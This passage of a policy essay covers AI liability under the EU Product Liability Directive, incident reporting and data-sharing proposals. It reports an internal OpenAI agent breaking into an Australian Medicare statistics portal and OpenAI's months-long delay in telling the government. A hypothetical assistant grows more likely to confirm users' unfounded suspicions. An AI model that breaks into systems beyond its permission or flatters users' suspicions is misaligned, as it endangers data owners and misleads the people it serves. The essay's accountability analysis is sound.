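The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will apply to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. It explicitly treats software as a product. Claimants must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but they don't have to prove that the company was careless.

Under the directive, a maker that still controls its software after the sale, for example through updates, can also be liable for a defect that appears later or for failing to supply a necessary safety update. The developer of the invented assistant hosts it and can change it at any time, so this rule would fit that developer well.

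The directive covers slow harms less well. It applies to death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data. A user who developed depression because of a defect might have a claim, but a doctor who forgot how to write discharge letters would not. A hospital's decision to cut training is also not a defect in the software, although a patient harmed by that decision might sue the hospital for negligence.

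The directive partly corrects the incentive not to look. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the company doesn't. A company that never studied the question has little to disclose, but it can't use its ignorance as a defence if the scientific knowledge of the time was enough to reveal the defect.

### Three months to tell a government

On June 19, 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and messages that the government released in November to reconstruct what followed.

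| Period | Days | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 to August 12 | 54 | OpenAI found and recorded the breach during a review of billions of agent runs |
| August 12 to September 10 | 29 | OpenAI knew of the breach but had not told Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| September 10 to 19 | 9 | The news travelled from the agency's inbox to the prime minister's office |

OpenAI may have recorded the breach before August 12, which would mean it waited longer to report it. It then emailed an address meant for security tips from the public, where staff first saw the message about 36 hours later. The agency confirmed the flaw on September 15, but the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator didn't hear about it until four days later. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese blamed OpenAI for the delay, as Kobie reported in *Australian prime minister says it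 took ‘way too long’* (2026).

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records, so the delay probably did little damage. Some of the delay may reflect confusion about where to send such a report. One participant in NIST's workshops asked where to report a model's behaviour as opposed to an ordinary security flaw, and OpenAI's email described the problem as a "security vulnerability". A named contact and a deadline would have removed most of the last two delays.

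### Proposals for sharing what companies know

Shared incident reporting is the most developed proposal. Several public databases of AI incidents exist, but Rao and colleagues note that each uses its own criteria and that monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. Experience in other industries suggests that reports need to lead to action. Stein and Dunlop write that incident reporting in healthcare works best when it comes with standard corrective measures. They also write that accident investigations have sharply reduced transport deaths, but only in high-income countries.

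Legal protection for people and companies that disclose problems would address the incentives more directly. US law bars the use of the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports in suits for damages, though courts can still admit its investigators' factual findings. A similar rule for AI could protect a company's analysis of a problem without hiding the underlying records from victims. Employees need protection too, since the public learned of Facebook's research on Instagram only through a leak. California protects some employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic risks, but that protection doesn't clearly cover reports of slow harms.

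Independent researchers have less reason than a developer to avoid bad news, but they need data. Pratt and Tanjaya suggest legal safe harbours and tools that let users consent to share their conversations. Business customers are harder to include, because developers have often promised to keep their data private.

In *Position*, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop want governments to connect three kinds of information: which organisations use which models, how people use the applications, and what incidents and wider effects follow. The UK's statistics office already does something similar with anonymised payment data, which it receives continuously from credit card providers. The developer of the invented assistant could send a statistics office monthly counts of homework conversations in each district, without the text of those conversations. The office could then check whether scores in supervised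 exams fell most where homework use rose fastest.

Neither party could run this check alone, and nobody would have to read a pupil's chats. The result would still only be a warning sign, because districts where use rises fastest may differ in other ways, such as having fewer teachers. The office would need to know when each school adopted the assistant, just as researchers knew when Facebook reached each college. It would also need counts from competing assistants, since pupils could switch between them.

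Pratt and Tanjaya recommended that governments commit to funding this kind of monitoring by September 2025, plan incident monitoring by March 2026, and extend monitoring to the use of the most powerful models by March 2027. In March 2026, Rao and colleagues still described information sharing as immature.

### Two findings about the invented assistant

Suppose the developer finds that an update has made the assistant more likely to confirm users' unfounded suspicions about other people. The fixed prompts show the same change, so the cause is in the system. Separately, the hospital group finds that doctors make more serious errors in unaided letters than before it cut their training, while the comparison hospital saw a much smaller rise. The developer and the hospital group could divide the work as follows:

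| Duty | Unfounded suspicions | Errors in unaided letters |
|---|---|---|
| Report the finding within 15 days | Developer tells the hospital group and the regulator | Hospital group tells the developer and the health regulator |
| Make the change | Developer restores the previous version | Medical director restores the full training course |
| Help the other party | Hospital group warns its staff and reports any effect on patients | Developer supplies the dates of its updates and the rate at which doctors edit drafts |
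| Check that the change worked | Outside researchers rerun the prompts and review new conversations | A senior doctor from outside the group scores the next two quarters' letters |
| Inform the people affected | Developer tells users what went wrong | Hospital group contacts any patient whose letter contained a serious error |
| Compensate for proven harm | Developer | Hospital group, unless the developer had advised it that the training was unnecessary |

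The reporting deadline is a maximum, and neither party should wait for the other before acting. The developer can restore the old version the same day. The hospital group can restore its training before the developer finishes checking for a model change, because the extra training would do no harm even if the update turned out to be responsible.

In the hospital case, the developer should also warn other hospitals that have licensed the assistant, without naming the group, because it is probably the only party that knows which hospitals they are. Some of them may have cut the same training without keeping a comparison hospital or asking doctors to write a letter unaided.
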